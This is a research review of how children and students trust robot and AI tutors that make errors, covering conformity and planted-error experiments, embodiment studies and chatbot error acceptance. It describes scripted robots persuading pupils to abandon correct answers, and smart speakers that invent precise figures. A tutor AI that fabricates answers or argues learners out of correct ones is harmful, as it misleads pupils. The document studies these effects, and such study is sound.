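An apology from the robot seemed to matter to the older children. After the partner began making errors, the odds that six- and seven-year-olds would choose the partner's name were about 3.3 times as high with an apologetic robot as with an apologetic human. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that these children took the woman's apology as mere politeness, but that the robot's seemed sincere because they didn't expect a machine to apologize.

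This evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. The researchers had planned a different analysis and describe this one as exploratory. Both partners in the comparison also apologised, whereas a designer would need to compare a robot that apologised with one that only admitted its mistake. In the main paper, the researchers list no significant difference between those two conditions among older children.

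Even if the effect is real, it would not clearly help pupils. The partner was wrong in every round after its first apology, so the children who kept trusting it got more answers wrong. An apology that preserves trust without making the next answer more accurate can encourage overtrust. The researchers also knew in advance which answers would be wrong and recorded apologies to match, whereas a language-model tutor that doesn't detect its own error can't apologise for it until somebody corrects it.

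### From naming games to a tutor

Children judge robots by their accuracy, and this is the safest finding to apply to schools. Researchers in several countries, using different robots and procedures, have found that children of about five are less willing to learn from a robot that makes obvious errors. If a robot tutor tells a class that 10 times 3 is 13, and then makes a few more mistakes of that kind, many pupils will probably start to doubt its other answers too.

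Pupils may still fail to protect themselves from the errors they are most likely to meet. In the usual experiment, the child recognises the error because she already knows what a cup is. In Flanagan's game, a buzzer reveals it. A student who asks what voltage an Arduino pin supplies has neither the knowledge nor a buzzer to show that the robot's answer of 12 volts is wrong.

The fifth round of Flanagan's game comes closest to that student's position. The partner had been right four times and was now wrong, without warning, about something the child did not know. The children followed it about as often as they had in the preceding rounds and became wary only after the buzzer. Without the buzzer, they would have had no reason to stop trusting the partner, although Flanagan and colleagues did not test a group that played without feedback.

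The game also cannot show how many children believed the wrong name in that round, because nobody asked them again later without the partner present.

The errors in Flanagan's game also came one after another, which made them easy to interpret, and it took two in a row to break most children's trust. If the tutor that gets 5 answers in 100 wrong makes its errors at random, a pupil who notices one in five of them will catch two in a row in only about one in 10,000 pairs of consecutive answers. A language model's mistakes may cluster in topics it handles badly, which would make such runs more common, but the pupil would still have to recognise them.

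By age four, children can tell which of two speakers is more accurate even when both make mistakes, if the difference is large. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments with human speakers, three-year-olds favoured the more accurate speaker only if that speaker had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds could also distinguish a speaker who was right 75% of the time from one who was right 25% of the time. The difference between tutors that are 99% and 95% accurate is far smaller, and a pupil could not detect it from a few lessons even if she noticed every error.

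Pupils may learn only later that a tutor is unreliable. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested whether five-year-olds can then reconsider what they heard earlier. Two women on video each claimed that a different object was the "Mido". The 42 children then saw one woman name familiar things correctly and the other call a baby a car and an apple a house. When the experimenter asked again for the Mido, 69% chose the object the reliable woman had pointed to, and 74% did so when both women were gone from view.

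This is encouraging because it suggests that exposing a tutor's errors could lead pupils to revise old beliefs as well as doubt new answers. But the children had heard the claims within the previous ten minutes, and the researchers excluded those who could not remember which woman had said what. The children also had another answer to switch to. A pupil who discovers months into the school year that her robot tutor makes things up may not remember which of her beliefs came from it, and the robot will usually have given her only one answer to each question.

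Names are also an unusual subject because nobody can work out by reasoning whether an object is called a toma, so the child has to rely on the speaker. With arithmetic, a pupil can check a sum, and a tutor can defend a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation. Either could change how she reacts to an error, so experiments on actual schoolwork are a better guide on this point.

Nearly all of these experiments showed children a robot on video, so they also provide little evidence about the effect of physical presence. The children who watched Nao on Zoom were in much the same position as a student in Salamanca talking to Sally's avatar on a laptop. The small Winnipeg experiment suggests that children also lose trust in a robot in the room when it makes errors, at least in a simple task, but it had no screen or loudspeaker for comparison. Five-year-olds responded similarly to Nao and Cozmo,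 which is evidence against a large effect of humanlike shape at that age but doesn't show whether being in the same room as a robot makes its errors harder to reject.

The age of the participants also makes it hard to apply these findings to secondary schools. Among the four- to seven-year-olds, older children were warier, but Flanagan's adults, whose average age was 34, kept more of their trust than the six- and seven-year-olds did. Nobody between those ages played the game, so a sixteen-year-old might react like a sceptical first-grader or like an adult who puts a few wrong answers down to bad luck.

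## What pupils did when a robot contradicted their schoolwork

Pupils doing schoolwork have often worked out an answer before the tutor tells them it is wrong, whereas children in a naming game have no answer of their own to defend. Researchers in Tanzania and Sweden have tested how pupils respond to a robot's deliberate errors about arithmetic, electric circuits and geometry. In every experiment, some pupils gave up right answers, but the rate ranged from 12% to 76%, probably largely because some pupils were much surer of their answers than others.

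### Agreeing with a group of robots

People sometimes repeat an answer they can see is wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed participants a line and asked which of three others was the same length. Several people secretly working for Asch answered first, and in most rounds they all named the same wrong line. Asch's participants made errors in 36.8% of those rounds, according to *The power of social influence*, and 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

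In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with three NAO robots in place of his human helpers. The robots sat at a table with the participant, turned to a screen showing the lines, and answered aloud before the participant did. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three gave the same wrong answer. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as social pressure.

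Adults who sat with three people made more errors when the group was wrong, as in Asch's experiment, but adults who sat with the robots did no worse than adults on their own. Children were more easily influenced. Of 43 pupils aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England, about half did the test alone and half with the robots. The University of Plymouth reported that those on their own scored 87% and those with the robots 75%. The children with robots did just as well as the others in the rounds that the robots got right, so distraction can't explain the difference. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's errors matched theirs, compared with the 50% expected if the children had chosen at random between the two wrong lines.

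Vollmer and colleagues interpret this as *normative conformity*, in which people go along with a group to be accepted, even though they know better. In *informational conformity*, people who are unsure treat others' answers as evidence. The researchers used lines because the right answer should be obvious, but children on their own still got 13% wrong, so some of those who agreed with the robots may have been unsure. The researchers also accept that the children may have deferred to the adult who ran the test, who treated the robots as fellow participants.

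A fall of 12 percentage points is modest, and most answers were still correct. No comparison group took the test with other children in place of the robots, so the result can't show whether robots exert more or less pressure than classmates. In an older experiment cited in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 42% of children aged six to eight conformed to three classmates, but the two figures may not be directly comparable. A robot tutor usually has no group behind it, so its influence has to come from what it seems to know and the reasons it gives.

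### Giving up an easy sum

In *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026) programmed a NAO robot to contradict 54 pupils, with an average age of 12.7, in the final year of two public primary schools in Tanzania. The robot claimed that 10 times 3 is 13. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 composed the replies in Swahili and the robot spoke them, while a laptop displayed each question with a picture and a choice of answers.

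Half the pupils worked with a robot that acted as a tutor. It stood slightly above their eye level, introduced itself as "Madam Mwajuma", praised right answers and explained wrong ones. The other half worked with a robot that acted as a peer. It sat at eye level, said it was ten and might need help with some questions, and asked the pupils to explain their reasoning. The pupils noticed the difference less than the researchers had hoped. Most of those with the peer still saw it as a tutor, mainly because it knew so much.

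Each pupil worked through five word problems from past national examinations, each of which 18% to 37% of candidates had solved. The researchers gave GPT-4 the correct answers and solution steps so that the only mistakes would be the planted ones. The sessions seem to have helped, as the pupils' average score on five problems of this kind rose from 1.13 before the session to 2.86 after it, but no group practised without the robot for comparison.

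The robot also asked four easy questions: 8 + 2, 15 − 10, 10 × 3 and 6 ÷ 1. It disagreed with whatever the pupil said, correcting wrong answers and responding to right ones with a wrong answer and a reason for it. It claimed that 8 + 2 is 16 because two eights make 16, and that 6 ÷ 1 is 1 because there is only one person to share the six. After a few rounds of discussion, the pupil gave a final answer.

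In a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils (94%) got four similar sums right. Yet 13 of the 54 (24%) gave up at least one right answer for the robot's wrong one. They did this for 26 of the 216 answers that all the pupils had given (12%). The true error acceptance rate is slightly higher, because some of the 216 were wrong to begin with.

A few pupils were much more vulnerable than the rest, which the class average does not show. Forty-one pupils never gave up a right answer. The other 13 gave up an average of two each, half of the sums they did, and only three of the 13 did so just once.

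| | Robot as peer | Robot as tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 108 | 108 |
| Answers changed | 15 | 21 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 14 | 12 |
| Other changes | 1 | 9 |

Pupils gave up almost as many right answers with the tutor (12) as with the peer (14), which hardly supports Rutatola and colleagues' suggestion that the peer was more persuasive. They base it on the share of pupils' changes that went from right to wrong, which was 93% with the peer and 57% with the tutor. The tutor's share is lower because its pupils made nine other changes, presumably from wrong answers to the right ones that the robot had supplied, and correcting more real mistakes would not make it less persuasive.

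The same problem affects another figure. Three pupils changed all four answers with the tutor, and the researchers describe them as following it uncritically. But based on the counts, at most one of the three could have started with four right answers, so the others must each have accepted at least one sound correction.

#### The pupils' reasons

When the researchers asked pupils why they had accepted answers they knew were wrong, they all gave much the same explanation. The robot had helped them with the hard problems, so they expected it to be right again and suppressed their doubts. One pupil had also noticed that the tutor praised every right answer and corrected only wrong ones, so when it corrected the pupil on an easy sum, the pupil concluded that their own answer had to be wrong. This inference was reasonable, since the tutor had previously contradicted only mistakes.

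These explanations fit the track-record view, since pupils could have come to trust a laptop just as much if it had helped them with the same problems. But no pupil worked with the laptop alone, and none started the easy sums with a robot that had a bad record. People's accounts of why they changed their minds are also weaker evidence than a comparison between groups.

Most pupils said they had recognized the errors, and some thought the errors were a trick to check their understanding. One recalled the robot suggesting addition for a question that clearly required multiplication and said, "I knew it was a test." Another liked the robot because its false suggestions had taught them to be confident. If the track-record view is right, we would expect pupils to excuse the tutor in these ways. But others listed the wrong answers among the things the researchers should fix.

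Because the pupils believed the robot was testing them, they may also have resisted its errors more than they would resist a real mistake. A pupil who suspects a trick has a good reason to defend her answer. If the robot made a plausible slip in a hard word problem, few pupils would suspect a trick or be able to spot the error. Three of the four teachers who took part thought pupils could correct the robot, but only on problems they knew how to solve. The fourth thought they could not, because the pupils believed the robot knew everything.

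Rutatola and colleagues expected pupils to defer to a robot in a teacher's role, because many Tanzanian pupils learn to treat the teacher as always right. One pupil praised the robot for not using corporal punishment when the pupil made a mistake. Pupils might give up fewer right answers where they risk less by disagreeing with a teacher, but nobody has repeated this experiment in another country.

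### Questions on which students were less sure

In the Swedish study of circuit questions, students deferred to a talking robot head in 117 of 139 disagreements. That total includes both cases where the robot was right and cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show how often the robot misled them.

González-Oliveras and colleagues tested 40 high-school students with an average age of 17.7. Each sat alone in a room at school with Furhat, a robot with a human face projected onto a mask. Furhat followed a script and did not use a language model. A screen displayed eight statements about circuits, one at a time, on material the students had covered in class. The student silently marked each statement true or false. Furhat then gave its own view and four arguments for it, and the student entered a final answer. Nobody told the students which answers were correct.

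The robot was right about six statements and wrong about two, which the researchers chose from topics that students had found easiest in a test a month earlier. Students' first answers to these two statements were right in 45 of 80 cases, and the robot argued against those 45 answers. Students switched to its wrong answer in 34 of the 45 cases (76%). On the other six statements, students first answered wrongly 94 times and switched to the robot's right answer 83 times (88%). The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

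The researchers also report that 30 of the 40 students ended up agreeing with the robot on both of the statements it got wrong. Twenty-five students gave up at least one right answer, and they did so 34 times in all, so nine must have given up both. The other 21 of the 30 had already got at least one answer wrong before the robot spoke. Across all 40 students, 35 of the 80 first answers were wrong, and the students changed none of these. The robot did not persuade them of anything new in those cases, but they still missed the correction that a good tutor would have given.

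The first answers also suggest that these questions were not very easy. Students got 56% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, there would have been about as many lucky right answers as wrong ones, so only about 10 of the 45 right answers would have come from knowledge. This is a rough estimate, because a student with a firm misconception will be wrong without guessing. But it agrees with the students' reports that they had been, on average, neither certain nor uncertain before the robot convinced them. A student who drops a guess after hearing four technical arguments isn't necessarily showing overtrust.

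But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because students who had done well in the earlier test gave way about as often as those who had done badly. The seven students who resisted the robot at their first disagreement gave way in 58% of later disagreements, compared with 94% for everyone else. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that resisting once may have made these students more confident, but the students may have been harder to persuade from the start.

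The experiment also helps to show what happens when nobody exposes a tutor's errors. In Flanagan's word game, children became wary after a buzzer marked two of their partner's answers as wrong. The Swedish students heard no buzzer, and they followed the robot as readily in the second half of the session as in the first, although its first error came on the third question. According to a questionnaire afterwards, they found the robot somewhat less convincing on the statements it got wrong, but this seldom kept them from changing their answers.

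### Why the figures differ so much

The Tanzanian pupils gave up 12% of all their answers, while the Swedish students gave up 76% of the right answers that the robot disputed. The difference in what was counted explains little of the gap. The Tanzanian pupils' robot disputed every answer, and nearly all of the answers were right, so counting only right answers would barely change the 12%.

A more likely reason is that almost all the Tanzanian pupils could do the sums, while the Swedish students' first answers to the disputed questions were only slightly better than chance. However, a later paper by the same Swedish team, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), shows that students can also give up an answer just after giving a good reason for it. In that study, 22 students from one class, with an average age of 16.5, worked on a three-part geometry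 problem with Furhat. One of two experimenters in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a prepared set, so that speech recognition failures would not disrupt the conversation.

The student and the robot solved the first two parts together correctly. The third part depended on a theorem about angles in a circle, which made angle Y twice as large as angle a. The robot insisted that it was four times as large. By then, 21 of the 22 students had named the theorem, stated the relation or used it in a calculation, and the last did so during the argument that followed. Even so, 14 (64%) ended up agreeing with the robot. Three gave in at once, 11 gave in after a debate, and the other eight held out.

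| | Easy sums, Tanzania | Circuits, Sweden | Geometry, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 54, average age 12.7 | 40, average age 17.7 | 22, average age 16.5 |
| Sign that they knew the answer | 94% got similar sums right | 56% of first answers right | All gave relevant reasoning |
| The robot's case | A weak reason, then discussion | Four technical arguments | Up to six arguments |
| Right answers given up | 12% | 76% | 64% |

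The quality of the robot's arguments probably mattered as well. A pupil can see at once that "two eights" has nothing to do with 8 + 2. The arguments about circuits used real terms and laws, and a student had to follow several steps to find the flaw. In the geometry debate, the robot mixed false claims with a true one, that two of the angles in the diagram were equal. It also appealed to how the figure looked and claimed to remember the answer. None of this proved that Y was four times a, but a student who had recently learned the theorem might well start to doubt her memory of it.

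The question format could have added to the effect. A student who begins to doubt her answer to a true-or-false question has only the robot's answer as an alternative. The geometry robot also ended the debate by asking the student to choose between its solution and hers. The pupils in Tanzania had several answers to choose from, so a pupil who briefly doubted that 8 + 2 is 10 would still have had little reason to settle on 16.

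Age alone is a poor explanation. The Tanzanian pupils were the youngest in the three school experiments and gave up the fewest answers, even though Vollmer's children gave in to robots and the adults didn't. The schools, robots and roles also differed, and no experiment has varied the difficulty of the question separately from the quality of the argument, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. A pupil learning new material from a robot tutor is in a position more like that of the Swedish students than that of a twelve-year-old defending an answer to 10 times 3.

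### The robot's manner and the students' experience with AI

González-Oliveras and colleagues also tested whether students would follow the robot less if it seemed unsure. They varied its manner on four of the eight circuit questions. The confident version said it was convinced, spoke 10% faster than normal, nodded and looked straight at the student. The uncertain version said it might be wrong, spoke 10% slower than normal, paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. A neutral version showed none of these behaviors.

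When students disagreed with the certain robot, they adopted its answer in 17 of 18 cases (94.4%). They did so in 19 of 23 cases (82.6%) with the neutral robot and 10 of 14 (71.4%) with the uncertain one, where a single student's choice could move the percentage by seven points. The difference between the certain and uncertain robots was statistically significant, but the difference between the neutral and uncertain ones was not.

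The robot was right on all four of these questions, so the result shows that hesitation made students less likely to accept a good correction. The study didn't test whether hesitation would also protect them from a bad one, because the robot always used its neutral manner when it was wrong. The researchers recommend that robots show uncertainty when their information is less reliable. This would help only if the robot hesitated mainly over its wrong answers and students discounted those answers at least as much as they discounted the right ones. Students still sided with the uncertain robot in most disagreements, perhaps because it seemed only slightly uncertain, as people who rated video clips of it beforehand had found.

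Pupils who used language models more than average were more likely to adopt the robot's answers, and they adopted its two wrong answers 71% more often than other pupils did. This difference may be due to chance. The researchers compared about two dozen traits, from shyness to trust in teachers, and reported no correction for this. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. If the difference is real, it could mean that pupils who are used to chatbots have learned to trust machines too much, which would be worrying as chatbots spread through schools.

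The team expected this result from their earlier geometry experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On a scale of chatbot use from 0 to 1, the 11 students whom the robot persuaded in debate averaged 0.73, while the eight who held out averaged 0.13. Both samples were small, though, so the link still needs testing, and experience with chatbots may not be the cause. Students who held out also rated themselves as better at mathematics, and those who are less sure of their own work may both use chatbots more and give in to a robot more easily.

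### Whether the pupils believed the robot

Children can give a robot's answer without believing it, and experiments with human groups show that the gap between what they say and what they believe can be large. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment by Haun and Tomasello in which four-year-olds went along with a majority more when they had to speak in public than when they could point in private. It also describes one by Corriveau and Harris in which children repeated an adult majority's wrong choice of the longest line, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. However, the paper's own finding, that conformity lasted at least a day in six-year-olds, shows that it does not always end when the group leaves.

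No school experiment retested pupils on the disputed questions on a later day, without the robot. The Tanzanian pupils took a written test after their session, but it contained only hard word problems. The researchers then told them about the deception, and their teachers went over the correct answers. This was right for the children, but it meant nobody could find out later whether any of them still thought that 6 ÷ 1 was 1.

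The interviews in Tanzania suggest a mixture of conformity and belief. Rutatola and colleagues write that pupils followed the robot while realising that it was wrong, which sounds like conformity. But the pupils explained that a robot which had been right so often must be right again, which sounds more like belief. Someone who suppresses a doubt may not be able to say whether they believed the robot or just went along with it. Because the sums were so easy, the next arithmetic lesson would probably correct any false belief.

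Students in the circuit experiment faced less social pressure in one respect, because they entered their final answers with a mouse while no experimenter was in the room. But Furhat was still facing them and had just asked whether they agreed. Afterwards, they rated how much Furhat had changed their minds at 3.4 out of 5 on average, lower than one would expect if every changed answer had reflected a changed belief. The questionnaire may have lowered that rating because it implied that the robot had not always been right. González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend a follow-up test to find out whether the new answers lasted.

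In the geometry experiment, the researchers asked students several times how much they trusted the robot. Immediately after the session, students whom the robot had persuaded in debate trusted its mathematical knowledge more than before. About ten minutes later, in another room, they gave lower ratings, although nobody had yet told them the robot was wrong. The last question asked about the robot as a partner for such exercises, so the ratings are not strictly comparable. González-Oliveras and colleagues suspect that the students had briefly raised their opinion of the robot to justify having agreed with it, and do not regard the agreement as evidence of a lasting change in belief.

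## Whether a body adds anything to a screen or a voice

The Tanzanian and Swedish pupils who gave up right answers were all working with a robot, so their results can't show whether a laptop would have persuaded fewer of them. Other researchers have compared robots with screens and loudspeakers. Adults have tended to comply more with a robot in the room, and in one experiment they learned more from it, but two small comparisons with children and older students found no clear difference. None of these researchers measured whether learners accepted a tutor's wrong answers. People also accept many errors from chatbots that have no body, so a school can't avoid the problem just by choosing a screen.

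### Changing only the body

A humanoid robot differs from a laptop in its humanlike shape and physical presence. A video of a robot has only the shape, and a smart speaker on a desk has only the presence. The avatar that Salamanca planned for its students' laptops would be about as risky as the robot if shape persuades pupils, but safer if presence does.

A fair comparison between a robot and a laptop needs the same words, planted errors, voice and task. Researchers can still overlook other differences. The robot may take longer to answer than the laptop, or be the first robot a pupil has met.

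In *Robots Playing Fair?*, Biswas and Murray (2025) had 71 participants play rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Participants trusted Pepper significantly more, but the two machines differed in much more than their bodies. They have different voices, and because rock-paper-scissors is a game of hand gestures, a player who can only hear the opponent's move has more reason to suspect cheating. Biswas and Murray attribute some of Pepper's advantage to its visible actions. Trust that an opponent plays fair is also closer to social trust than to competency trust.

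### Twenty studies of children's trust

In *A Meta-analysis on Children’s Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) screened 414 papers and combined the numerical results of 20 studies. The participants were between 3 and 17 years old, and a typical session with a robot lasted 17 minutes. For each comparison, the researchers calculated how much more children trusted or liked the more humanlike version than the more robotic one, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means children trusted or liked the more humanlike version less. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

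| Outcome | Analysed | Effect of humanlike features | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competency trust | Alone | 0.168 | −0.073 to 0.408 |
| Competency trust | Together with social trust | −0.256 | −0.445 to −0.067 |
| Social trust | Alone | 0.179 | −0.019 to 0.377 |
| Social trust | Together with competency trust | 0.179 | −0.046 to 0.404 |
| Liking and friendship | Together with social trust | −0.540 | −0.995 to −0.085 |

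The second row is the basis for the meta-analysis's best-known finding, that children have less competency trust in more humanlike robots. Stower and colleagues call the evidence tentative. They suggest that a humanlike robot may raise expectations it then fails to meet, or that children may associate a mechanical look with a machine's intelligence. If either explanation is right, a humanlike body would make a tutor's errors easier to reject, the opposite of what the embodiment view predicts.

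But the effect on competency trust is positive in the first row and negative in the second. This reversal seems to come from a few studies of robots that made errors, which provide little evidence about bodies. The estimate for those robots changes from 1.800 to 0.202, while the estimates for a robot's behaviour (−0.308), its body (−0.111) and comparisons with a human (−0.220) are the same in both analyses. Stower and colleagues had counted a robot that made errors as the more humanlike one because earlier research had found that people see faulty robots as more human.

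That first estimate would mean that children trusted a robot much more after it made a mistake, which conflicts with most of the naming experiments. The estimate rests on only three results, and the researchers call it surprising.

The result most relevant to a school's choice is the estimated effect of the robot's body on competency trust, −0.111. Only two of the studies of competency trust compared different bodies, and the confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from −0.583 to 0.362. A body could therefore reduce children's trust moderately, increase it somewhat, or make no difference.

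Small samples are a problem throughout this research. Studies that measured competency trust in separate groups of children had 40 participants on average. Stower and colleagues calculate that a study of that size had an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average one. An 80% chance would require 558 children in each group. They also warn that significant results from such small studies are more likely to be false positives.

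The meta-analysis left out studies in which children only watched a robot on video or only met a virtual character, so most of the naming experiments would not have qualified. It also excluded studies of adults, of teenagers alone, and of children with autism or conditions such as diabetes. The last search for papers was in January 2020, so it covers no robots that use ChatGPT.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

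Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues (2012), in *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, came close to varying only whether a tutor was physically present. They gave 100 adults, mostly Yale students, four logic puzzles in which numbers beside a grid indicate which boxes to shade. Some participants received short recorded lessons from Keepon, a small yellow robot shaped like a snowman. Others received lessons from the same set of recordings, with either a video of Keepon or only its voice. In all three groups, a program chose lessons on skills each person seemed to lack.

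The last puzzle was the first one turned on its side, though nobody appeared to notice. Participants with the robot in the room solved it 5.8 minutes faster than they had the first time, compared with 3.9 minutes for the video group and 3.4 for the voice group. Their average finishing time was 7.6 minutes, against 8.7 with the video and 9.1 with the voice. The researchers report that both sets of differences were statistically significant. However, a standard test on the published averages and standard deviations doesn't show a significant difference in finishing times, so the improvement scores are the better evidence.

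The content of the lessons may have mattered more than the robot's presence. Another group had the robot, Keepon, in the room but received lessons chosen at random. They took 10.3 minutes to solve the last puzzle, longer than the people who heard only a voice but got lessons suited to them.

All of Keepon's lessons were correct. If a robot's presence helps people learn, it might also help them learn its mistakes, depending on why it helps. Leyzberg and colleagues suggest that a robot in the room may have more authority, or that its novelty may make people pay more attention. Authority would probably lead pupils to accept more errors, whereas closer attention might help them notice them.

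There is better evidence that a robot's presence affects what people are willing to do. Leyzberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people complied more with a robot in the room than with a video of the same robot. One of the robot's requests in that line of research was to throw a book into a bin. People can do that without believing anything false, so the result is better evidence of conformity than of belief.

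*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and that people saw them more positively. However, it tallied only the direction of the effects, so it can't show how large the advantage is.

#### Children and older students

In *Comparing Robot Embodiments in a Guided Discovery Learning Interaction with Children*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme tested 28 pupils, aged 7.9 on average, at a British primary school. The children sorted pictures of aliens onto two planets on a large touchscreen and had to discover the rule that aliens with yellow legs belonged on the purple planet. A NAO robot commented on their choices and gave hints. Fifteen children had the real robot opposite them, while 13 had a virtual NAO of about the same size on a monitor.

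The children improved by 1.7 points out of 12 with the real robot and 2.4 with the virtual one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They looked at the real robot for 9.4 seconds of each minute and the virtual one for 7.5. When a child hesitated, the robot suggested an alien to move next. Children immediately followed 89.5% of the real robot's suggestions and 77.7% of the virtual robot's.

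The difference in following suggestions was not statistically significant either, but the experiment was too small to rule out an important effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 percentage points in favour of the virtual robot to 27 in favour of the real one. This experiment also appears to be one of the two comparisons of bodies in the meta-analysis, so the two results are not independent.

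The task gave the children little reason to rely on what the robot said. They could try the alien it suggested without penalty, and the touchscreen marked every move with a tick or a cross. Many children had started with the hunch that purple aliens belonged on the purple planet and orange ones on the orange planet. On the pictures where this hunch led to the wrong answer, they got 9% right before the session and 77% afterwards, with no significant difference between the real and virtual robots. Feedback and hints together seem to have corrected a false belief equally well with either robot, but a pupil who asks a robot tutor a factual question usually gets no tick or cross to show whether the robot's answer is right.

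Ackermann, Henke and colleagues tested 56 students with an average age of 17.75, some of them adults. All of them used the tutoring program Betty's Brain with robot characters on the screen, and one group also had physical robots beside the screen. The physical robots' presence was not significantly related to the students' performance or to how humanlike they found the characters. Since both groups had the on-screen characters, the study tested adding robots to existing software, which is the choice many schools will face.

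### Humanlike shape and supposed abilities

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a machine's shape separately from its physical presence by showing it only on video. Each of 785 adults watched one of eight versions of a three-minute video in which a woman plans a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a humanoid robot or a smart speaker and had one of four voices, ranging from a basic computer voice to a real man's. Both the body and the voice affected how humanlike people found Otto, but neither significantly affected how much they trusted it.

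This is a problem for the embodiment view, which holds that seeing a machine as more human makes people believe it more. The experiment was much larger than the studies of children, with about 390 people watching each body, so it had a good chance of detecting even a small difference. But Otto never made a mistake, because the researchers didn't want its performance to affect trust. The viewers also had no answers of their own to defend, and nobody was looking at them and waiting for a reply.

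*The Minds That Matter* kept the robots' shape the same and varied what children believed about them. In three experiments with 287 children aged six to nine, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi used pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour. They described the "mind" robot as able to understand things, remember and make choices, the "heart" robot as able to feel love, happiness and sadness, and the "body" robot as able to feel hunger, pain and tiredness. They described a fourth robot as having none of these abilities. Every robot had a humanlike body, so the "body" label refers only to bodily feelings.

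In the second experiment, children rated from 0 to 3 how much they would like to learn from each robot. The mind robot averaged 2.0, the heart robot 1.6, the body robot 1.5 and the fourth robot 1.0. The children considered the first three about equally similar to themselves, so similarity alone can't explain why they preferred to learn from the mind robot.

The third experiment tested whether this preference affected what children believed. Two robots gave different invented names to an unfamiliar object, and 48 children chose which to believe. Children older than about seven and a half tended to believe the mind robot over the heart robot, and those older than about eight and a half also favoured it over the body robot. When another 48 children chose which robot's generosity to copy, those older than about eight and a half again favoured the mind robot over the body robot. Younger children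 showed no reliable preference.

Older primary pupils therefore seem to care whether a machine can think, even when its appearance stays the same. A language-model tutor on a laptop can use what a pupil said earlier and reply sensibly, so the pupil may think it has a mind even though it has no body. The experiments can't show whether she would trust it as much as a robot, because no child judged a speaker or laptop that was described the same way. The robots also had no record of being right or wrong, so their reputations depended entirely on what the experimenter said.

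### Errors from tutors without bodies

University students have accepted many errors from a text-only chatbot. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave physics exercises to students with a background in the subject. ChatGPT was available to 27 of them and a search engine to the other 12. Nearly half of the solutions that students reached with ChatGPT's help were wrong answers they believed were correct.

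That figure is a share of all the ChatGPT-assisted solutions, including any correct ones, so the students must have accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions or more, possibly many more. The researchers did not plant errors, so some of the mistakes may have been the students' own. Current models would get more of these exercises right, but the result still shows that students who know something about a subject can easily miss mistakes in a finished solution.

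The students pasted the exercise straight in for 42% of their ChatGPT queries, compared with 4% of their search engine queries. Krupp and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were not thinking much about the problem. A chatbot, like a robot tutor, usually gives one answer, while a search engine returns several pages that may disagree. The Tanzanian pupils accepted a smaller share of errors from their robot, but their sums were much easier to check than university physics.

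Telling students that a text tutor is an AI may affect their social trust in it without much changing their competency trust. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 university programming students two text tutors and said that one was human and the other an AI, although the same person wrote all the replies. The students reported few consistent differences in the value of the feedback, but they often doubted that the AI could care about them. A robot's face might similarly make a tutor seem more caring without making its facts more believable, but the experiment did not include a robot.

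#### Smart speakers

In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues let 30 children aged five and six choose whether to ask a person or an Amazon Echo, a small loudspeaker that runs Alexa, where three unfamiliar animals live. The children preferred to ask the Echo, but when the two gave different answers, they did not reliably believe it over the person. The Echo was right every time, while the person claimed, for example, that tarsiers come from Alaska and Antarctica. Some children therefore rejected a machine's correct answers, but the experiment can't show how often they would accept its errors.

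Wojcik and colleagues suggest that the children may have felt obliged to side with the person, who was in the room and had feelings, unlike the Echo. They propose repeating the test with the person on a phone or video call. If children then believed the Echo more often, that would support the idea that a person's physical presence makes a false answer harder to reject. Researchers would still need to test whether a robot's presence has the same effect.

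Younger children may even prefer a machine that makes things up. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues asked 124 children aged 5 to 12 to pick the better of two smart speakers. When asked, for example, how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, one speaker gave an exact 15-digit number, and the other said it didn't know because a precise answer was impossible.

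Younger children more often chose the speaker that gave an exact answer. For questions about the future, most children preferred the speaker that admitted ignorance from about age eight, but for questions about an impossible count, they did so only from about age ten. Salamanca's plan to have its robot say "I don't know" might therefore work better with high school students than with six-year-olds, who could take the honest reply as a sign of a worse machine. However, the children were judging the speakers rather than learning from them, and nobody tested whether they believed the stated number of leaves. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on children's trust in smart speakers had not yet covered wrong answers.

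### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a body on whether children accept a language-model tutor's errors. Some researchers varied the body and others planted errors, but no experiment in the table did both, and only the Tanzanian robot used a language model.

| Experiment | Learners | What the researchers varied | Measured acceptance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
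| Kennedy and colleagues | Children of about 8 | Robot in the room or on a monitor | No |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Students of about 18 | Screen with or without physical robots | No |
| Leyzberg and colleagues | Adults | Robot in the room, video or voice | No |
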